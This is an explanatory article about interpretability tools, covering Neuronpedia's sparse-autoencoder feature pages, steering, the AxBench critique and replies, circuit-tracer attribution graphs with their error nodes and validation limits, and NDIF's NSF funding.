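Scoring is meant to catch inaccurate labels. In the usual method, a second language model gets the label without the examples and predicts how strongly the feature will fire on each token of some new text. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values. Lin and Chanin (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that labelling with a leading model is expensive and scoring costs even more. Scores also depend on the text used, and a label can predict a feature's strongest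 activations well but miss most of the weaker ones.

Finally, a text-embedding model turns each label into a vector, with similar meanings close together. This is what makes search by meaning possible.

### Reading a feature page

Each feature has its own page with a permanent link. The page for feature 4671 of the layer-12 SAE shows most of the standard items.

| Item | Feature 4671 | What it means |
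|---|---|---|
| Label | "specific version updates and release details for software" | A language model's guess at what the feature responds to |
| Label method and model | oai_token-act-pair, gpt-4o-mini | OpenAI's method, which pairs tokens with activation values, run on a small and cheap model |
| Location | blocks.12.hook_resid_post | The residual stream after layer 12 |
| Positive logits | "enhancements" 0.59, "revisions" 0.54, "revamped" 0.54, "tweaked" 0.52 | Output tokens that the feature makes more likely |
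| Negative logits | "Vikipedi" −0.46, "judge" −0.36 | Output tokens that it makes less likely |
| Activation density | 0.626% | Share of tokens on which it fires |
| Similar features | Ranked by cosine similarity | Other features that point in nearly the same direction |

Feature pages also show the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and visitors can enter their own text to see whether it activates the feature. They can comment, add the feature to a list or embed the page in another website.

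Feature 4671 activates on one token in 160. That seems like a lot for text about software releases, and words such as "revamped" and "tweaked" can describe anything that has been revised. So the label may fit the feature's strongest examples but be too narrow for the rest. A visitor could test this by entering a sentence about a revised essay or a renovated kitchen.

Other pages support their labels more or less strongly. A Gemma 3 feature labeled "the concept of drift" promotes tokens that fit the label well, including "drifted", "drifts" and "driftwood". It fires on only 0.004% of tokens. Another feature is labeled "phrases related to website features and user engagement", but the tokens it promotes include "IRT", "797" and "ureau", and it promotes none by more than 0.08. The label could still be right, because the feature could act mainly through later layers, but only the example passages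 support it.

### Two ways to search, and the API

A search by meaning compares the query with the features' labels, so someone who types "dishonesty" gets features with labels about lying or deception, even if none of the labels contains that word. But if the labelling model gave a feature the wrong label, a search for the concept it actually represents will probably miss it.

In a search by inference, the visitor enters text, and Neuronpedia runs it through the model and returns the features that fire most strongly. This can find a feature with a bad label or no label. But the results also include features for everything else in the text. If the visitor is looking for a feature for lying, a sentence in which someone lies about a car will also activate features for cars, punctuation and the past tense, so it helps to try several sentences and look for features they have in common.

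Programs can do all of this through the API, which Neuronpedia calls the first for interpretability. The API limits how fast each user can send requests. Lin and Chanin ask researchers who want many features to download the exported files instead of fetching them one at a time. These files contain the top activations, labels and other metadata.

### Steering with a feature

Steering with a feature changes an activation $x$ to

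$$x' = x + \alpha w$$

Here $w$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. Visitors choose the strength, the sampling temperature and the random seed, and can use their own vector in place of a feature.

Some researchers prefer clamping, which sets the feature to a fixed value $\alpha$ whatever it was before. Jørgensen and Hansen do this by changing one entry of $z$, decoding the result, and adding back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, this simplifies to

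$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,w_f$$

where $z_f$ is the feature's original value and $w_f$ its direction. In the toy example, clamping the third feature to 10 gives $(3.1, 3.9) + 5.02 \times (0.6, 0.8)$, or about $(6.1, 7.9)$. Simply adding 10 times the direction gives $(9.1, 11.9)$, since the feature was already at 4.98.

The strength $\alpha$ must be high enough to have a visible effect, but not so high that the model's output becomes repetitive or unrelated to the question. Features also differ a lot in how strongly they normally activate, so a sensible $\alpha$ for one may be far too high for another. One remedy is to set $\alpha$ as a multiple of the highest activation Neuronpedia has recorded for the feature.

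### What the site holds

By October 2026 Neuronpedia held over five terabytes of activations, labels and metadata. The models it covers range from Pythia-70M, with 70 million parameters, to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Most of the SAEs come from individual researchers and other groups, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, Goodfire, EleutherAI and the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University.

Neuronpedia covers some models more fully than others. Its largest collection is Gemma Scope 2, which has more than 64 million features across ten Gemma 3 models, according to Chanin and colleagues. The home page gives only 50 million for the whole site, so it is probably out of date or the search leaves some features out. Some of the Gemma Scope 2 features belong to transcoders, sparse networks that reproduce what an MLP layer does and that Neuronpedia uses for its circuit graphs. When Lin and Chanin announced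 SAEs from Alibaba's Qwen Scope in May 2026, they listed only one middle layer for each of three Qwen 3.5 models. Features from that layer would not include a concept that the model computes only in a later one.

Researchers who want features for another model or layer can train an SAE with SAELens, a library from the same organisation. It supports several kinds of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size.

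Besides dictionaries of features, visitors to the site can now browse attention heads with HeadVis, a tool developed with Anthropic. By June 2026, HeadVis covered more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, according to *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026). Two newer methods don't use a fixed dictionary of labelled features.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses two language models to describe activations in ordinary text. A verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, so nobody has to supply correct ones. Neuronpedia hosts Anthropic's NLAs for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, each for a single layer. By default, API users can request 120 explanations an hour, of up to 16 tokens each. NLAs can confabulate, producing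 fluent but wrong descriptions. A good reconstruction doesn't rule this out, because the reconstructor may rely on wording that a human reader would understand differently. Lin and Chanin found that a verbalizer can sometimes write a passable label for an SAE feature, but they don't know why it works and call the experiment "super unscientific".

The Jacobian lens lists words that an activation in the middle of the model would tend to make it say. The logit lens has a similar aim, but directions in the middle of a model may not mean the same as they do at the end. The Jacobian lens first translates the activation with a matrix $J_l$ for each layer $l$, which *jspace-lenses*, a set of lenses from an independent replication, defines as

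$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

This is the average effect of a small change in the layer-$l$ activation at token $t$ on the final residual stream at that token and later ones. *Anthropic's J-Lens* explains that the average is taken over many prompts (1,000 in Anthropic's work) because the result for a single prompt would reflect that prompt's quirks. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) shows the lens on a Qwen model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The top entry is "spiders", which appears in neither the question nor the answer.

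Tests by outsiders have given mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. *J-Lens*, a post about a failed replication on GPT-2, found that the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's own next token at all 11 layers. However, GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and recovering the next token is not the lens's main purpose. In October 2026, Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced an improved version of the lens, the J++ Lens.

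### The engine behind the site

Neuronpedia serves stored pages without a GPU, but steering, search by inference, NLAs and the Jacobian lens need a live model. These four tools now run on interp-engine, which Lin built mainly on vLLM, a serving engine that nnsight can also use.

*vLLM Hook v0* (2026) explains that engines like vLLM are fast partly because they drop functions that researchers depend on while developing a model. The IBM paper presented a plug-in for programming model internals on vLLM five months before interp-engine came out. According to Lin, standard vLLM gives access only to the residual stream, whereas interp-engine's 34 points include some inside the attention step. Each point has the same name in every model, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. Without shared names, a researcher comparing two models has to find out what each developer called the corresponding module and whether the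 two modules are equivalent.

Lin puts interp-engine's throughput for large models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash at over 40 times that of Hugging Face's Transformers library, the common way to run open models. In his demonstration of the Jacobian lens on that model, interp-engine was about 7 times faster. Both figures can be right, since throughput usually counts the work done for many requests at once. But both come from Lin, who developed the engine, and most users will notice a speedup closer to 7 times. He also compared interp-engine's outputs for more than 50 models with those of other engines, and found errors in some of the others. This check is useful because a small error in an activation is much harder to notice than a crash. The faster engine lets Neuronpedia host larger models and allow each visitor more requests.

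### Do the features do what their labels suggest?

This speed helps only if the labels are right and SAE features are a reasonable way to divide up what a model represents. The best-known test is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Stanford. It took 500 concepts at a time from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope and tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 texts containing it, and another 72 texts did not contain it. Methods that need training used these 144 texts. The detection test measured how well each method distinguished new texts with the concept from texts without it. Some of the new texts were deliberately hard, because they used a related word in a different sense.

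In the steering test, the model had to answer ordinary instructions while working the concept into its reply. GPT-4o-mini gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the score zero. This lowers the score of a model that talks only about the concept. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and tested the method on the other half.

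The table gives averages over the four layers. A detection score of 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Describe the concept to a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Train a small set of extra weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Train one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus average without | 0.942 | 0.239 |
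| SAE, chosen by label | Use the feature whose label supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, chosen by examples | Use the feature that best separates the 144 texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | Ignore the model and count words | 0.914 | not tested |

Prompting beat the SAE features on steering by a wide margin. Difference in means, which needs only two averages and a subtraction, did slightly better than the SAE features, winning 58.7% of the comparisons with ties counted as half. Several other methods that learn from labelled examples steered worse than the SAEs, including linear probes, which scored 0.098.

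The two SAE rows are the most informative for a user of Neuronpedia. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked whichever feature best matched the examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So for many concepts, the SAE had a feature that fitted the label much better than the one it was assigned to. This is a serious problem for a site where people search by label. But the features that were better at detection were no better at steering, so wrong labels can't fully explain the SAE's results.

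Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which they say are often about particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Stanford NLP lists one AxBench concept as instances of the word "super" and another as "specific entities and locations relevant to the context of the document", which could fit almost any news article. The comparison also puts SAEs at a disadvantage, because an SAE feature is fixed and scores badly if its label misdescribes it, while a method trained on texts written to match the label will learn the label even if it is wrong.

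### The reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether better labels would help. They used human-written labels, the tags that users put on their own posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums on subjects from cooking to physics. For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature fired and predicted the tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They compared these predictions with the real tags and, after filtering out rare tags and features with little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with the matched features and scored the replies using AxBench's approach.

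On several forums, the features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. They still did worse than prompting overall, but most of the gap disappeared on the concept score alone. As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, and these did about as badly as AxBench had found.

This is not clearly a win for SAEs. The features were the 50 best matches from a dictionary of about 131,000, and the tags were popular topics such as baseball, which are easy to work into a reply. Prompting also scored higher with these tags than with Neuronpedia's labels. The comparison with LoRA is only rough because its score came from other concepts and layers. Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept in AxBench, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen say AxBench used one strength for all features, which would have put SAEs at a disadvantage.

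Choosing the right features may matter as much as labelling them well. The features that the new method picked steered better than random ones, even under their old Neuronpedia labels. This suggests that some SAE features are useful for steering a model's behaviour but many are not, and that a feature page doesn't make it obvious which ones are useful.

AxBench compares ways to produce a given concept, and prompting is the sensible choice for that purpose. Jørgensen and Hansen start from the dictionary instead, and ask whether a feature with a well-supported label causes what the label describes. They call steering "controlled damage" to a model and don't recommend it for products. Steering can still give researchers good evidence about a feature, because it tests an effect and not just a correlation.

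Even with better labels, we would not know whether SAE features are the right units. In the toy example, changing $\lambda$ turned one feature into two, and neither answer was more correct. Jørgensen and Hansen warn that an SAE's features are not guaranteed to be a complete list, and cite work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data learned different features. So a model may represent a concept even if a search for it finds nothing.

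SAEBench, by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues, compares SAEs with one another, and Neuronpedia hosts the SAEs and their results. This helps a researcher who has decided to use an SAE choose one, but the top-ranked SAE could still perform worse than prompting. There is also no list of a real model's true features to check an SAE against. SAELens has added SynthSAEBench, which Neuronpedia announced in April 2026. It contains 16,000 synthetic features that the developers know in advance, so a test can count how many an SAE recovers. Good results would be encouraging, though real activations may be messier.

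### When one method is the easiest to use

Neuronpedia makes SAE features very easy to find and steer with, and that affects what researchers study. For example, AxBench, the field's main critique of SAEs, tested ones that had pages on the site. Wu and colleagues chose Gemma-2-2B and 9B for AxBench partly because SAEs were available for them, and left out the SAEs for the 27B model because nobody had published labels. Jørgensen and Hansen add that AxBench used SAEs with relatively many active features per token because those were the ones Neuronpedia had labelled. They suspected that this had hurt the results, but it made little difference in their own tests.

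Neuronpedia hosts concept vectors from AxBench, the source of this criticism, and Lin added concept search for that collaboration. Visitors can also cross-check the interpretation of an activation using the NLAs and the Jacobian lens, which have different weaknesses.

A user can treat a label as a guess, enter new text to see if the feature fires where it should, and compare the results of steering with those of a plain prompt. They can also compare them with steering by difference in means. The 144 example texts for one concept cost less than a cent at the prices Wu and colleagues report, and Neuronpedia accepts the resulting vector for steering alongside its own features.

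## How are Neuronpedia's circuit graphs made, and what do they show?

A circuit graph, or attribution graph, estimates how the features active on a single prompt affected one another and the model's next token, whereas a feature page describes one feature across many texts. For example, Gemma-2-2B continues "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model may have computed this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it may have used a learned direct association between Dallas and Austin. A graph can help a researcher tell which happened.

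The method comes from Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which extends an algorithm from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024).

### Replacing the MLP layers

It is hard to trace how SAE features in one layer affect those in the next, because the MLP between them is nonlinear and each feature's effect depends on which others are active. Researchers can avoid this problem by replacing the MLP with a transcoder, which has the same parts as an SAE but learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. They can then follow the signal through a small number of active features.

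A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The imitated output of layer $\ell$ is then

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations of layer $\ell'$. Cross-layer transcoders give shorter and simpler graphs, but they have many more decoder weights.

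Neither kind is a perfect substitute. When Ameisen and colleagues put their largest cross-layer transcoder, with 10 million features, into an 18-layer test model, the model's top next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. Those prompts excluded any that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it.

They therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model, measure what the transcoder missed at each layer and token, and add that back as a fixed error term. They also fix the attention weights, and the denominators the model uses to rescale its vectors, at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but because this is true by construction, it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

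### From features to edges

With these parts fixed, direct effects between features are linear. If a feature's activation doubles, its direct contribution to a later feature doubles too. The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features (a separate node for each token where a feature is active), the error terms and the likeliest next tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

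$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = d_s^{\top} J\, e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ is its decoder direction and $e_t$ is the target's encoder direction. The matrix $J$ describes how the residual stream and attention carry a signal from the source to the target. If both features are at the same token and the signal doesn't pass through attention, $J$ is the identity and $w_{s \to t}$ is the dot product of the two directions. If the signal moves from token $j$ to token $i$, $J$ includes the attention head's $A_{ij} W_O W_V$, with $A_{ij}$ fixed at its value for this prompt. For a cross-layer feature, the formula has one term for each layer that the feature writes to before the target.

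The weights of the edges into a feature add up to the feature's value before the threshold is applied, apart from any constant bias. A single backward pass, the calculation that also produces gradients, computes the weights of all the edges into one target.

### Adding up the indirect paths

An edge covers only the direct effect. "Dallas" could also affect "Austin" through a Texas feature, and real graphs have chains with many steps. To add them up, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total going into its target, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, with a row for each target and a column for each source, the total influence is

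$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

The first term counts direct effects, the second counts paths with two steps, and so on.

Take a graph with only three nodes: the token "Dallas", a Texas feature and the output "Austin". Suppose the Texas feature has an activation of 2 and each unit adds 1.5 to Austin's score, so that edge is 3. The edge from Dallas to Texas is 4 and the edge from Dallas straight to Austin is 1. Austin's inputs total 4, so Dallas supplies 0.25 of them and Texas 0.75. With the nodes in the order Dallas, Texas, Austin,

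$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad N^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.75 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom row of $B$ gives the influence on Austin. Dallas has an influence of 1, of which 0.25 is direct and 0.75 goes through Texas. A graph like this would suggest that the model mostly used the intermediate step.

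Suppose the transcoder missed part of the computation, and an error node also supplies 4 to the Texas feature. Dallas then provides only half of that feature's input, so its influence on Austin falls to $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.625$, and the error node has the other 0.375. The graph's replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens, here 0.625.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the software prunes it. It ranks the nodes by their total influence on the output and keeps the top ones until they account for a chosen share of that influence, then does much the same for edges. The default shares are 80% for nodes and 98% for edges, according to PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, which describes the software package that Neuronpedia's graphs rely on. Ameisen and colleagues say this typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one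 edge in 500. They chose the thresholds by hand, and their results for one prompt about an acronym show that the choice matters a lot. Completeness here is the share of the important nodes' inputs that the remaining graph accounts for.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Published graphs don't all use the same settings. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) starts from the 4,096 most influential features and keeps 95% of edge influence, while *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) starts from 7,500 features. A node may therefore be missing from a graph only because the graph was pruned more heavily.

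### Tracing Dallas to Austin

A visitor to Neuronpedia clicks "New Graph", types the Dallas prompt and gets a graph of Gemma-2-2B a few seconds later. Clicking a node shows the nodes that contribute most to it, the nodes it affects most and, for a feature, the usual label and example passages. The visitor then pins the interesting nodes and groups those that seem to have the same function into a "supernode".

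Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, link to a graph of this prompt in which they had already grouped the features. They put six features at the token "Dallas", from layers 4 to 20, into a supernode named "Texas". They also grouped five features for "capital", two for "state" and four for naming a capital city. According to Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, the site's older labelling method described one of those last four, feature 5943 in layer 21, as a mix of locations, political words and code, while the newer method labels it "cities".

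The grouped graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but so far this is only a hypothesis. To test it, Hanna and colleagues traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found features for California. In the Dallas prompt, they then multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value, within layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. These figures are for a slightly different wording, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Visitors to Neuronpedia can try something similar by pinning a node and clicking "Steer".

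This is good evidence that the model has features for the state and that they can determine which capital it names. It is weaker evidence of how much the model normally relies on them, because −4 and 10 are extreme settings. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B's graph has "shortcut" paths straight from Dallas to Austin alongside the path through Texas. So the model seems to use both routes, and the swap to Sacramento doesn't measure how much each contributes.

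In another test, Hanna and colleagues gave the model the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which it normally continues with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the features for Spanish to −2 times their original value, it continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changed as they had predicted, but Jordan never played for the Celtics, so the intervention may have affected more than the language.

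### How the tool became public

Anthropic published its first graphs in March 2025, in *Circuit Tracing* and a companion paper. They covered a small Anthropic test model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders couldn't repeat the work because they didn't have access to either model's weights.

On 29 May 2025 Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that applies its circuit-tracing method to open-weight models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as part of the Anthropic Fellows program, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Users had made almost 5,000 graphs on the site by mid-June and over 7,000 by August. They can also upload graphs made elsewhere. The site also has Anthropic's own graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which give an unusual look inside a closed model, though visitors can't make new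 graphs of it.

circuit-tracer runs on ordinary research hardware. Hanna and colleagues say a free Google Colab GPU with 15 GB of memory is enough for Gemma-2-2B. A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself, so the library leaves their decoders on disk until it needs them. This lets it handle models of up to 14 billion parameters, where earlier open-source tools stopped at 2 billion. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that tracing takes a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3.

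*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey and colleagues, August 2025) is a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. It concludes that EleutherAI's and Goodfire's own versions of the method reproduced many of the original findings and gave "generally sensible" graphs, with some parts that nobody could interpret. For example, Goodfire traced GPT-2 on "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be above 11. Some features suppressed numbers below 11, but only when the first year ended in a number close to 11. Others promoted large numbers whatever the input was, and one promoted even numbers after an odd year, which doesn't help the model choose a number above 11.

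At first, circuit-tracer worked only with models that the TransformerLens library supports. Version 0.3.1, which Chanin and colleagues announced in January 2026, can use nnsight instead. With nnsight, it can trace any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library once someone has written a short mapping of where the model's parts are. Neuronpedia could then offer graphs of Gemma 3. This is a technical link between NDIF and Neuronpedia, separate from the site's own use of nnsight to run models.

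Users don't yet seem able to run traces on NDIF's computers, though Hanna and colleagues planned to allow it. The PyPI page for circuit-tracer lists only Neuronpedia, Python and the command line as ways to use it. The page also describes the nnsight option as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient. The bigger obstacle for large models is that someone has to train transcoders for them first. The largest model with transcoders listed on the page is the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, far smaller than the Llama-3.1-405B that NDIF hosts.

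### How much ends up in error nodes?

Tracing stops at an error node because the node has outputs but no inputs. Ameisen and colleagues compare two graphs of the same prompt in their 18-layer model. The replacement score is 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, so error nodes account for 39% and 63% of the influence on the output. The completeness scores are much closer, at 0.80 and 0.78, because completeness counts each explained step even if the whole chain does not reach the prompt. These scores are for one prompt, but cross-layer transcoders also did better on average.

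The share can be far higher on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written in scrambled letters, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what triggered the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues also say that errors block the important paths in many cases.

Larger dictionaries help, with diminishing returns. Lindsey and colleagues tried a more direct fix, retraining a set of GPT-2 transcoders so that the model's predictions would stay closer to the original's when all the transcoders were in place. The predictions did get closer, but the average replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

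Most recent work aims to make good transcoders easier to get. By April 2026, circuit-tracer could also use a set of transcoders trained by researchers at Meta, which keeps a fixed number of features active per token. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders at scale. Training them takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 hours on an H100 GPU for a set with 2 million features for Gemma-2-2B, and about 3,800 hours for one with 5 million for Gemma-2-9B.

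### What frozen attention hides

Because the method fixes the attention weights, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues say this makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model picked out "Sally" because it came after "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph links the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right.

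Attention weights can be traced too, at a price. Before its final normalisation, and leaving out a scaling constant, the score that sets how much token $i$ takes from token $j$ is

$$x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j = \sum_{f,\,g} a_f\, a_g \left( d_f^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_g \right)$$

if features $f$ make up the residual stream at token $i$ and features $g$ make it up at token $j$. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are two more of the head's fixed matrices. Each term belongs to a pair of features, for example "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". With 100 features at each token there are 10,000 pairs, for a single head and a single pair of tokens.

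Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds them to the graphs. The August 2025 review noted that nobody had yet reproduced this on open models.

In April 2026 Neuronpedia added a related method from the OpenMOSS team, as Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. It replaces the attention layers as well as the MLPs with sparse features. The attention features appear in the graph as triangles, next to the round transcoder nodes. Selecting a triangle shows the features and pairs of features that did most to make the model attend from one token to another. So far the method works only for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and it adds a second set of learned features that may also be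 wrong.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, change the model instead. They train it further until it uses only about 0.4% of its attention connections, and report that the original training loss does not get worse in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Circuits for particular tasks then have up to 100 times fewer edges. But these are circuits in the retrained model, which may not do the task in the same way as the original.

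### Different transcoders, different graphs

Two sets of transcoders can produce quite different graphs of the same computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With per-layer transcoders, the graph had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. With cross-layer transcoders, that path was reduced to features in layer 1. The シmpler graph is easier to read, but it hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other from layer to layer. If the original model also has this loop, the simpler graph is misleading.

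Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Researchers therefore group features by hand, which is slow and leaves room for wishful thinking. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to form and label the groups automatically, in a format that Neuronpedia can display.

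A deeper problem is that the graphs may obscure how a model represents numbers. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry, but graphs of addition contain features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders "shatter" the geometry because training rewards them for preserving information, not geometry. They also point out that a graph shows how the model computed one sum, not how it adds in general.

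One way to avoid these problems is to trace circuits without transcoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and trace circuits through the neurons directly. Ameisen and colleagues had found that both kinds of transcoder clearly beat neurons on their measures, including how easy the units were to interpret. The two results are compatible because the first compares neurons with SAE features and the second compares them with transcoders. If the neuron method holds up, researchers could trace circuits in a new open-weight model on the day it comes out, without first training transcoders for it.

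leogao (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, goes further and trains models whose weights are mostly zero. The resulting circuits apply to all inputs and not just to one prompt. Neuronpedia has a viewer for one of these models, which OpenAI trained on Python code, with a warning that nobody has fully validated it. This approach can't explain a model that already exists.

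### How often do interventions confirm a graph?

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by switching off one feature and measuring the change in another. The graphs' influence scores and the measured changes had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Influence scores also predicted changes in the output better than direct edges or activation strength did. A strong path in a graph is therefore usually worth investigating, but it isn't reliable enough to accept without a test.

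They also made the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The differences grew quickly over the following layers, especially in the size of the effects, so long chains in a graph are more doubtful than short ones.

In the published case studies, interventions mostly had the expected effect. For 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 in that column would have given 92.

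These successes don't give a general success rate. The researchers chose the prompts, usually changed whole groups of features at once, and checked only whether the effect went in the right direction. They also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge all of this and call the validation "very coarse". By their own standard, a good graph should predict the effect of changing any feature, at any layer, on any other.

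Stricter tests for particular claims are more practical for now. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes 2026 work in which Hanna and Ameisen studied whether models plan rhymes. They counted a model as planning only if it represented the rhyming word before writing it and that representation had a causal effect on the word. A graph can suggest where to look for such a plan, but checking for the causal effect requires an intervention.

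## Who pays for the two services, and who decides?

The US government pays for NDIF through the National Science Foundation. Foundations, individual donors and at least one AI company pay for Neuronpedia. Users pay nothing for either service, so both depend on funders who could stop giving.

### NDIF's $9 million

NSF's award to Northeastern became public in early May 2024 through announcements including Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024). Award 2408455 runs for four years, from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, an entry on HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal award data.

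NSF "obligates" the $9 million, meaning it legally commits to pay it, in instalments. It had obligated $1,609,400 when the award began and a total of $6,191,643 by August 2025, when HigherGov last updated the entry. That is 69% of the money about a third of the way through the term, well ahead of an even schedule. The other $2.8 million was planned but not yet obligated, though NSF may have committed some of it since.

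The award is formally a cooperative agreement, although NSF called it a grant in its announcement. US law distinguishes the two by how much the agency expects to be involved in the work. Under a cooperative agreement, the agency expects to be substantially involved, for example by reviewing annual plans or approving major changes. An agency that awards an ordinary grant mostly stays out of the work, and the university reports on its progress.

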